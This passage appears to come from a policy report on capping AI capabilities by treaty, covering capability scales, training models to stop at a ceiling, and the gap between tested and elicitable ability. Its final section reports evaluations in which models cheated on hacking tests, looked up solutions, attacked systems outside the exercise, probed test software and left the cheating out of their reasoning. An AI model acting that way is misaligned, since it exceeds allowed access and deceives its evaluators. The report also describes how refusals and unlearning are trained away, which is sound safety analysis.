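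Measurement is getting harder partly because timing long tasks takes a lot of labour. If four people each attempt a 1,000-hour task, they use about two working years in total and take about six months even if they work in parallel. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would nearly triple in that time. Nguyen and Fithian think it will be difficult to extend the scale past about 30 hours.

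Under a cap, however, AI systems would not improve while people timed the tasks. A hundred tasks of 1,000 hours would take about 200 working years, which is a lot for a nonprofit but very little for two governments enforcing a treaty. It would be harder to find tasks of that length that are single pieces of work with a checkable result. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

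### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different approach, which needs no human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind its index. Each AI model *m* has an ability *C*ₘ and each benchmark *b*, meaning a standard set of test questions, has a difficulty *D*_b. The expected score is

score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*( *α*_b ( *C*ₘ − *D*_b ) ), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

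The function *σ* is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope *α*_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability.

Suppose every slope is 1. Model A takes an easy test and a medium one, scoring 73% and 27%. Model B takes the medium test and a hard one, and also scores 73% and 27%. On the logistic curve, a score of 73% means the model's ability is one unit above the test's difficulty, and 27% means it is one unit below. If the easy test has difficulty 0, A's ability is 1 and the medium test's difficulty is 2. B is one unit above the medium test, at 3, which puts the hard test at 4. B is therefore two units more capable than A, although they shared only one test. The formula also predicts their scores on the tests they didn't take.

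| | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Medium test (difficulty 2) | Hard test (difficulty 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A (ability 1) | 73% | 27% | 5%, predicted |
| Model B (ability 3) | 95%, predicted | 73% | 27% |

Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to matching 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 on the paper's scale and 150 on the one Epoch publishes now. Treaty drafters could easily set both the zero and the unit by specifying the scores of two well-known models.

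A more serious problem is that a system's score can change when the system hasn't. All the scores are calculated jointly, so adding a benchmark can shift every system's estimated ability. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. A system that complied with a legal ceiling could therefore end up above it because someone published a new benchmark.

If drafters froze the list of benchmarks, strong systems would all score close to 100%. In the example, a model of ability 8 would score 98.2% on the hard test and a model of ability 10 would score 99.8%, and a few mistakes in the answer key would hide that difference. A frozen list would have to include tests with difficulty well above the ceiling from the start, but Ho and colleagues warn that difficulty estimates are least reliable for tests on which hardly any model does well.

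### Scores built from a profile of abilities

The index represents ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places in images. Two systems with the same index can therefore have different strengths.

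Some definitions of AGI score these strengths separately. *A Definition of AGI* divides intelligence into ten abilities, each worth up to a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, described in the previous section, could be used the same way. An inspector who sees all ten scores will notice if one ability is far above the rest. But a law with a single limit has to combine the scores, usually by averaging them.

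Suppose a system scores 90 in nine abilities and 250 in a tenth, such as hacking, on a scale where the best human expert scores 100. Its average is 106, so a ceiling of 110 on the average would allow it. The same ceiling would rule out a system that scores 112 in everything, though that system is probably much less dangerous. If scores stop at the human baseline, as they do in *A Definition of AGI*, the 250 becomes 100 and the first system's average drops to 91. The geometric mean, which people sometimes prefer because it penalises weaknesses, is just under 100 for the original scores. A severe weakness is good evidence that a system isn't an AGI, but it doesn't make the system's hacking any safer. Limiting the highest score instead of the average would rule out the first system, but it would require the separate ceilings and exemptions that the previous section discussed.

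### Lewis's argument that the scales have no equal steps

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which a step of one unit is the same amount everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Without such a scale, people can't say how much better one system is than another. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

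The Epoch index gets its equal steps from the logistic curve, on which moving from 27% to 50% counts as one unit. Other curves fit about as well. In one comparison, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic. Lewis concedes that swapping curves changes only the details. The larger difficulty is that the index assumes the same curve, shifted and stretched, suits every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

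Time horizons are measured in a real unit, but equal gains in minutes may not be equal gains in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. Lewis suspects that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady progress by AI would appear as exponential growth in the horizon. The logarithm of the horizon would then be the better measure, and it does rise roughly in line with the Epoch index.

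Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis suggests that equal steps in the logarithm of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the relation will be regular for tasks longer than a day, where it could turn flat or steep again.

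If Lewis is right, claims about the speed of progress are also in doubt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in 2024, around when companies released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis points out that test-makers began publishing many more reasoning tests at about the same time, and that the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The models might therefore have been improving at a constant rate while the scale stretched, though Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's more recent estimate for Anthropic, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. An uneven scale would add further error to that estimate.

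Lewis doesn't rule out a better scale. Early thermometers also disagreed with one another. Physicists needed a long time and a good theory to work out what temperature was, and AI has no such theory yet.

### Which rules need equal steps

A simple ceiling still works if Lewis's argument is right. Stretching or squeezing a scale changes the distances between systems but not their order, so any system that was under the limit stays under it. In symbols, if *h* is any increasing function, then *C* ≤ *L* exactly when *h*(*C*) ≤ *h*(*L*). The argument is a bigger problem for rules that depend on distances.

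| Rule | What the scale has to get right |
| --- | --- |
| No system more capable than a named model | Order |
| All systems between two named models | Order |
| No system more than 10% better than the best human | Order, equal steps and a true zero |
| A ceiling that rises by the same amount each year | Order and equal steps |

A band therefore works as long as drafters mark both ends with actual systems. Specifying a narrow band is harder, because "mildly superhuman" describes a distance above human ability. A safety margin has a similar problem. If inspectors want developers to stop a little below the limit to allow for testing errors, someone has to decide how much capability "a little" is at that point on the scale.

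The choice of scale causes the most trouble for schedules that raise the limit each year. By Ho and colleagues' conversion formula, an increase of 0.2 units a year on their index slightly more than doubles the time horizon each year, so a limit of 12 hours would pass 24 hours after one year and 96 after three. On the index itself, the same increase looks slow and steady. A rule that added 12 hours a year would look equally steady in hours but would permit smaller and smaller steps on the index. Governments could still publish a threshold for each year and check systems against it, but they couldn't use the index to judge whether next year's step was as cautious as this year's.

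Policing a limit on the rate of progress would be even harder. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues' index usually detected a sudden doubling in the rate within two or three months. But when the rate had not changed, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. An inspector could use it to decide where to look more closely, but hardly to accuse another country of breaking a treaty.

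Even the order of systems can depend on how much each ability counts. Suppose one system scores 120 in programming and 80 in vision, and another scores 95 in both. With equal weights, the first averages 100 and the second 95. If vision counts for three-quarters, the first falls to 90 and the second stays at 95. Under a ceiling of 97, the first system would be illegal with equal weights but legal when vision counts for three-quarters. The weights would have to be negotiated, and a country whose companies were strong in programming would want programming to count for less, so that their systems scored lower. Test conditions such as the scaffold and the amount of inference compute can also change the order.

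### Measuring beyond the best humans

Scales tied to human performance are weakest at the levels where people would like to put the ceiling. A task that no human can do has no human completion time. When METR's contractors fail at a task that other people can do, METR can use an expert's estimate, but there is no time to estimate for a problem nobody has solved. Giving people longer, or letting them work in teams, would extend the scale somewhat. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. Any number of hours would be a guess, and it is reasonable to answer that the physicist would never have discovered it.

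The problems in the Epoch index must have known or checkable answers, but no person has to be able to solve them. A computer can verify a formal proof that no mathematician could have found, or time a program to see whether it runs faster than any version written by a person. Researchers could therefore build tests in mathematics and programming that continue well above human level.

Developers can also use automatic checks to train their systems by reinforcement learning, which is largely why AI has improved so quickly in these fields. A scale made from checkable problems would therefore tend to measure AI where it is strongest. It would reveal little about an AI's ability to choose a research direction or persuade a government, tasks whose results are vague or take years to arrive. People usually ask an expert to judge that kind of work, as METR did with the evaluations its models designed.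 This method works as long as the expert knows better than the system. Once a system is better than its judges, an idea that looks useless to them may be a mistake or something they don't understand.

A ceiling could also be written as a rating based on contests between systems. In chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% against them. Chess programs surpassed human players long ago, but people can still rank them by having them play one another. The best programs would nearly always draw from the normal starting position, so organisers start them from unbalanced ones. Inspectors could perhaps run similar contests in which one AI defends a computer network and another attacks it.

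Contests between AI systems rank them without reference to human performance, and a ranking is enough to set a ceiling. But contests don't show how far the systems surpass people, because the best chess programs never lose to a human. Lewis also doubts that winning every game makes a program infinitely better at chess, since much of its advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

Drafters could define an expert-level ceiling by comparing the AI with people. They would hire top experts, give them and the AI the same work, and stop development once the AI did better at nearly all of it. This would be slow and expensive but possible, because the experts exist. For a ceiling slightly above expert level, the only usable reference would be another AI system, which somebody would have to build before anyone knew whether it was safe to stop at that level.

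## Building a system that stops at a chosen level

Suppose governments have agreed on a capability ceiling, expressed as a score on a fixed set of tests. Developers who want to build right up to it can control capability only indirectly, through the size of the model, the data and the amount of training. To stay under the ceiling, they could train the model less, leave certain skills out of its training, or train it as usual and then try to remove the capabilities it shouldn't have.

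### What scaling laws predict

Training less is the obvious place to start, because some of its effects are very regular. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers track the average error, or loss. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to whatever came next. A common scaling law for it is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the amount of training text, counted in word fragments called tokens. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, since text is partly unpredictable. Developers find *A*, *B* and the two exponents by training a series of small models. If *α* is 0.3, making a model ten times larger halves the second term. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the law also predicts how the loss falls as developers use more compute. Lawmakers rely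 on a looser version of this link when they set thresholds in training compute.

However, a cap on loss isn't a cap on capability, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. It can fall slightly while one skill goes from useless to excellent. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, had no trend, got worse for a while, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Small details of the set-up also mattered. A common-sense quiz gave irregular results in one study but a clean trend in another, which offered more answer choices.

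Some of this irregularity is probably avoidable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks ability closely across models of different sizes and designs, as long as the training data stays the same. But developers often change their data, and each change could shift the relation between loss and ability.

### Sudden jumps

In 2022, some researchers reported abilities that small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. If such jumps were common, a careful developer could go from well under a ceiling to well over it with the next larger model. Sceptics replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and only a flawless answer counts. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of the problems. At 95% per step it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a jump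 in the score. The jump still matters if someone needs all 20 steps to work, as in a cyberattack, but a developer who measures accuracy on each step can anticipate it.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. They trained small models on addition, using hundreds of copies that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. At some sizes the copies split into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than any in the training data and one that couldn't, with few copies in between. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might see a sudden jump that was partly due to luck. The two groups remained when the team replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Capabilities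 Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 410 million weights, some skills also appear at unpredictable moments within a training run, although the overall loss falls smoothly.

The same recipe could therefore produce one system under the ceiling and another over it. Nobody knows how much the most advanced models vary between training runs, because training one dozens of times would cost too much. The variation is probably largest for skills a model can only just learn, and in a capped model some of those would be near the ceiling.

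### How accurate forecasts are

Some forecasts of test scores have been quite good. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores at Apple directly from training compute:

−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

*Q* is the fraction of questions the model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing, and *C* is the compute. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school maths problems. OpenAI had earlier forecast GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, though some problems didn't follow the trend.

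A developer can solve the formula for compute to decide how much to train. Suppose a model scores 60% and *α* is 0.3. Ten times the compute halves −ln *Q* from 0.51 to 0.26, which gives a score of 77%. If the ceiling is 77%, allowing for an error of 2 points means using about 30% less compute than the formula gives, and allowing for 5.6 points means using nearly 60% less.

Conditions also favoured these forecasts. The recipe stayed the same, and the researchers left out scores less than five points above chance because they were too noisy to fit. The method therefore needs smaller models that can already do the task a little. Near a ceiling at or above expert level, many of the tasks people care about most would be ones that smaller models can't do at all.

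It also covers only pretraining, whereas much of a modern system's skill comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well AI models and statistical methods could predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%. On their scale, 0 is no better than assuming the curve stays flat, and 1 is perfect. The best forecaster scored 0.66 on loss curves but only 0.43 on reinforcement learning reward curves. No method reliably identified the runs that would fail. Shorter forecasts are easier. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first half of one model's later training to predict the rest, with an average error of about 4% of the range. But it predicted proxies for ability, which correlated strongly but not perfectly with test scores.

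### Stopping at a checkpoint

Developers could test a model during training instead of relying on a forecast. They already save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and could test each one and stop as the scores approached the ceiling. If a checkpoint exceeded the ceiling, they could delete it and return to the previous one, so the overshoot would be no more than the model had gained between two tests. This also deals with much of the randomness in training, because the tests measure what this particular model has learned. The method is only as good as the tests, but it is probably the most accurate way to reach a chosen level.

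A pretraining checkpoint is unfinished, and later training, called post-training, can add a great deal. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a good example. In July 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that British and American evaluators had scored it at 32.2% for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for top US models. Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's Kimi blog describes as the same model with much more post-training.

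On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and an unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's test of long programming projects, the released version of K3.1 Pro improved on K3 by only about five points, from 56% to 61%. Moonshot says that its extra reinforcement learning brought stable, predictable returns, but the gains on these two related skills were very uneven. Developers who stop pretraining early would therefore have to stop far enough below the cap to allow for gains from later training, and the margin they need may differ greatly from skill to skill.

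### Leaving skills out of the training

Moonshot didn't release the version that scored 90.5%. It planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, and *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company didn't want the release to advance the frontier of hacking ability. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the growing hacking skill to security material in the general data it used between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

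Each task in the test gives the model a program, its source code and a short hint, and the model has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The released model solved 81% of the tasks. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro without the removal had gained 57 points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only about a sixth. Much of the remaining gain probably came from general programming ability, since finding flaws in software mostly requires understanding what the code does. K3 had also finished pretraining before Moonshot removed anything, and its pretraining data presumably included plenty about security.

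The result shows that partial, late removal may achieve little when the unwanted skill is close to a wanted one. Moonshot's target was also relative. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Such a limit rises whenever the closed models improve.

Filtering from the start can do much more, at least for factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list taken from papers on the subject, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side, and their general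 knowledge was unaffected.

The experimenters then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on the missing kind of text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, over 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use the answer when the prompt included a passage containing it. A filtered system with a search tool might therefore look up much of what its training left out.

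Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and compared removing individual tokens from the training data with removing whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the factor was only about 30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology, but none in more distant subjects. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging for using filtering on much bigger systems.

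The same trend appeared in models that read proteins instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. One task was to predict the effects of mutations. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, further training on viral proteins restored even the largest model's lost performance, at a cost of about $80 in computing. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, this took less than 0.5% of the compute used to train the model originally.

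O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any part of it. Hacking seems to fall in between. A developer could filter out details of known software flaws, but a model learns the necessary programming skill from most of the code it is trained on.

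### Removing skills after training

It would be more convenient to train one model on everything and then remove the unwanted knowledge. Researchers call this removal unlearning. A well-known method, RMU, trains the finished model further so that its internal activity becomes random on an unwanted topic but stays much the same on other text. The model then performs very badly on the topic, often worse than a model that was never trained on it.

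An unlearned skill comes back quickly with further training. When Rathi and Radford trained their models on medical text again, the model unlearned with RMU needed 13 times fewer tokens to catch up with an ordinary model than the one trained on filtered data did. Most of its improvement came almost immediately. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing unlearning methods can consistently be undone within several hundred training steps. In their own tests, even training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics. This is probably because unlearning mostly makes shallow changes and leaves the knowledge in the weights.

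Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped the models from using dangerous passages in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall results by combining the two, but no combination held up when the models were trained further and then given questions with the relevant passage attached.

### Inability and refusal

Most safeguards on today's models work differently, by training the model to decline certain requests. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, whereas a model under a capability cap can't. The two can look the same to a user, who gets no useful answer from either.

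People can get around a refusal with a cleverly worded request, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusal away. A refusal also limits what a system does only as long as the system keeps refusing, so it offers little protection against a system that doesn't do what it is told, which is the case a cap is largely meant for. Refusals are still useful against ordinary misuse, and they can be combined with filtering. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model was easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered one.

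Inability is a matter of degree, since more training can give almost any model new skills. Evaluators can use such training to look for hidden abilities. A practical measure of how firmly a developer has limited a skill is how much work it would take to restore it.

| How the developer limited the skill | What it takes to restore it |
| --- | --- |
| Training the model to refuse, or unlearning | Often a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer |
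| Filtering biology text from a 6.9-billion-weight model | Up to 10,000 steps, costing under $100 by Maiwald and colleagues' estimate |
| Filtering viral proteins from a 3-billion-weight model | $47–79 of computing |
| Stopping the training early | The training that the developer left out |

The costs are for small models and assume that someone already has suitable data. Getting that data may be the harder part, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. The biology collection they used and similar material had cost over $200,000 to make. That expense could stop an amateur but not a large company or a government, which are the parties most likely to break the cap under a treaty. They would have the weights, the money and probably the original data. Stopping early is the only method in the table that would leave them with a lot of training still to do, which inspectors would have some chance of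 noticing.

### Whether removals add up to a ceiling

Developers might still try to build a general ceiling by separately removing each skill that is too strong. Weakening a few of the strongest skills could bring an uneven system closer to a band without making it worse at everything else.

However, it is hard to see how filtering could limit general ability, because it depends on finding the documents that teach a skill, and no particular set of documents teaches a model to reason or plan. Filtering many subjects would also remove a lot of training data. A dozen filters that each removed 8.4% of the documents, as in the strictest biology experiment, would remove everything if none overlapped. Better filters would remove far less, but subjects also depend on one another, as biology did on medicine.

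The more capable a system is, the less its missing knowledge is likely to hold it back. Even the 6.9-billion-weight models could answer questions from a passage they had just read. A human expert who has never studied virology can learn a good deal of it from textbooks in a few months, and some definitions of expert-level AI require the ability to learn new skills as people do. A system that met such a definition could probably learn virology the same way, and much faster. Developers would have to keep the textbooks out of its reach during use as well as out of its training data, which would be difficult for a system that is supposed to do the work of any professional.

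## Why a test score does not show the most a system can do

A developer who tests each checkpoint and stops training near the cap relies on scores from one particular prompt, scaffold and budget. The cap also has to cover what other people could get from the same weights with better methods.

### Capability and performance

A system's performance is what it did under the methods that testers tried. Its capability is what it could do under the best available method. A method here includes the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the inference compute and any further training. If *S*(*m*) is the score with method *m*, then

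performance = the largest *S*(*m*) over the methods tried

capability = the largest *S*(*m*) over all available methods

A test uses some of the available methods for drawing out a system's abilities, so performance can equal capability but can't exceed it. The difference between performance and capability is called the elicitation gap. If a system legitimately scores 70% with any method, its capability is at least 70%. A failure doesn't set an upper limit, because the best method may be one that nobody tried.

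The word "available" also needs limits. With unlimited further training, anyone could turn a weak model into a strong one, and every model would count as equally capable. A treaty might count only methods that need less than, say, 1% of the original training compute. Its drafters would also have to decide whether methods invented next year count. If those methods count, a system's capability can rise while its weights stay the same.

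### Where the gap comes from

A model's score can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al.) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised the share solved by a version of GPT-3 from 18% to 79%. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so that phrase probably adds little today, but instructions still matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's newest model as brilliant at hard problems and poor at working out what the user wants. People who know how to approach it get far more out of it, and a tester who doesn't could easily record a failure on a problem the model can solve.

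Tools let a model do things it can't do by producing text alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave models web search and biology software and asked them to design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models can now find the DNA sequences they need in online databases without being told which ones to look for, but they still struggle to put the pieces together in the right order.

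AISI also used a public test of software engineering to measure the effect of scaffolds. In late 2024, the best scaffold built by outsiders raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. The difference has since narrowed. AISI doesn't know whether scaffolds now matter less, whether the test has become too easy to show a difference, or whether scaffold builders haven't caught up with the newest models.

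The number of attempts matters most when success is rare but easy to recognise. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A system that breaks into a network on 5% of its attempts has a 92% chance of getting in at least once in 50 tries. Testers also need many attempts to estimate the success rate. AISI normally runs each task ten times, and METR runs each one six times. A system that succeeds 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing all ten attempts, and one that succeeds 39% of the time has about the same chance of failing all six.

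More inference compute usually helps, though not always steadily. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 performed on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. On the standard setup, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at the lowest level of reasoning effort and 62.7% at the highest. A tester who compared only the first two settings might have concluded that reasoning made the model worse. The highest setting also cost the least, at about $26,000 for the whole test compared with $50,000 with no reasoning, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves.

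Further training can raise a score more than any of these. Moonshot's extra post-training, described earlier, nearly tripled Kimi K3's score on a test of exploiting software flaws. Whether this counts as revealing an existing capability or creating a new one depends on where the rule sets its limit on cost.

### One model with two scores

That test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games played on a grid. Nobody tells the system the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by acting and watching what happens. The score compares the number of actions it uses with the number a typical successful human player needed, and 100% means finishing every level at least that efficiently.

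Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same weights, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard setup gives the model a record of its past moves and brief notes but discards the private reasoning behind them. The adapted setup also keeps that reasoning, and it summarises the record when it gets too long.

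Suppose a treaty sets a ceiling of 80% on this test. (Nobody has proposed this, and most people would consider the games a poor guide to danger.) A regulator should use the 100% score, because it was achieved honestly and so shows that people can get at least that much out of the system. The 70.3% score shows only that one way of running the model doesn't bring out everything it can do.

A regulator enforcing a ceiling needs to know how much each model can do at its best, but the standard setup holds some models back more than others. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, still has good reason to keep that setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after an earlier dispute with OpenAI, ARC Prize said using one setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

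| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard scores are from Faisal, and the adapted ones match the table in ARC Prize's *Results*. A regulator who used the standard setup would ban Fable and permit Astra, although Astra scores higher when both run on software that suits them.

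The adapted software contains no knowledge of the games. It gives the model access to its own earlier thoughts, as OpenAI's ordinary products also do. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with this software, and even with reasoning switched off it scored 96.7%, well above its best result on the standard setup. These results count against attributing the higher score to the software instead of the model, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* roughly did.

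The objection would hold for a scaffold that contained the solutions, because the score would then measure what the scaffold's builder knew. The scaffold that Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* falls between these two cases. It makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. This is a general method for investigating something unfamiliar, but the builders could look at the public games while they worked on the scaffold.

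Their results also show how quickly a score can go out of date. On the public games, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% with the official software. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported 38.3% after the company let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old messages. With Zeng and colleagues' scaffold, it scored 95.35%. Part of that score came from replaying, with more reasoning, the games on which it had scored below 80 and keeping the better result. A regulator with an 80% ceiling would have approved the model on either of the first two scores.

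### What better use of a model is worth in training compute

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, so researchers sometimes convert an improvement into training compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new method. They surveyed published techniques and ran no new experiments. Most of the techniques gave the same improvement as multiplying training compute by more than five, and some by more than twenty. Those that needed further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

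For a more recent example, one can apply the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to test scores, −ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^*α*. If a new method raises the score from *Q*₀ to *Q*₁, the gain is

(ln *Q*₀ / ln *Q*₁)^(1/*α*)

With *α* at 0.3, OpenAI's two settings had about the same effect on GPT-5.6 Sol as multiplying its training compute by 12. By the same formula, Zeng and colleagues' scaffold was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 265,000. With *α* at 0.5, the two multipliers fall to about 4 and 1,800.

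The larger figures can't be taken literally, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula to ordinary benchmarks and there is no reason to expect puzzle games to follow it. More training also may not make up for a missing memory, just as a person who forgot every plan after each move would play badly however much they had studied. Compute-equivalent gains make sense for modest improvements on tests where scores rise smoothly with compute, but the largest improvements tend not to be of this kind.

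A scaffold's effect can be measured without the formula by comparing it with the effect of a new generation of models. In AISI's software engineering results, which run to October 2025, no new model with a basic scaffold matched the previous generation's best combination of model and scaffold. Good scaffolds raised scores on that test by more than a new generation of models did. If governments had banned new models but not new scaffolds, scores could still have risen by about as much as a new generation would have added.

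### Leaked questions and cheating

The errors described so far make a system look weaker than it is, but a score can also be too high. If test questions and their answers get into the training data, a model may remember the answers without being able to work them out. Suppose a fraction *ℓ* of the questions leaked, the model gets all of those right, and its true success rate on new questions is *q*. Its score is then

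*ℓ* + (1 − *ℓ*)*q*

A model that can solve 60% of new questions would score 72% if 30% of the test had leaked.

The usual defence is to keep questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers report leading scores only on unpublished sets of puzzles, one of which they keep fully private. Comparing public with private scores can reveal a leak, but not reliably. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones using the standard software, but the public games may be easier.

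Cheating is harder to deal with because it happens during the test. In AISI's hacking tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. AISI used another AI model to check the records for rule-breaking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often, which suggests that the details of a developer's training matter more than ability.

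Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI staff also read the records by hand before publishing any capability result, and they know of no successful cheating that affected a published score. Reading the records takes time and can fail to catch cheating. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

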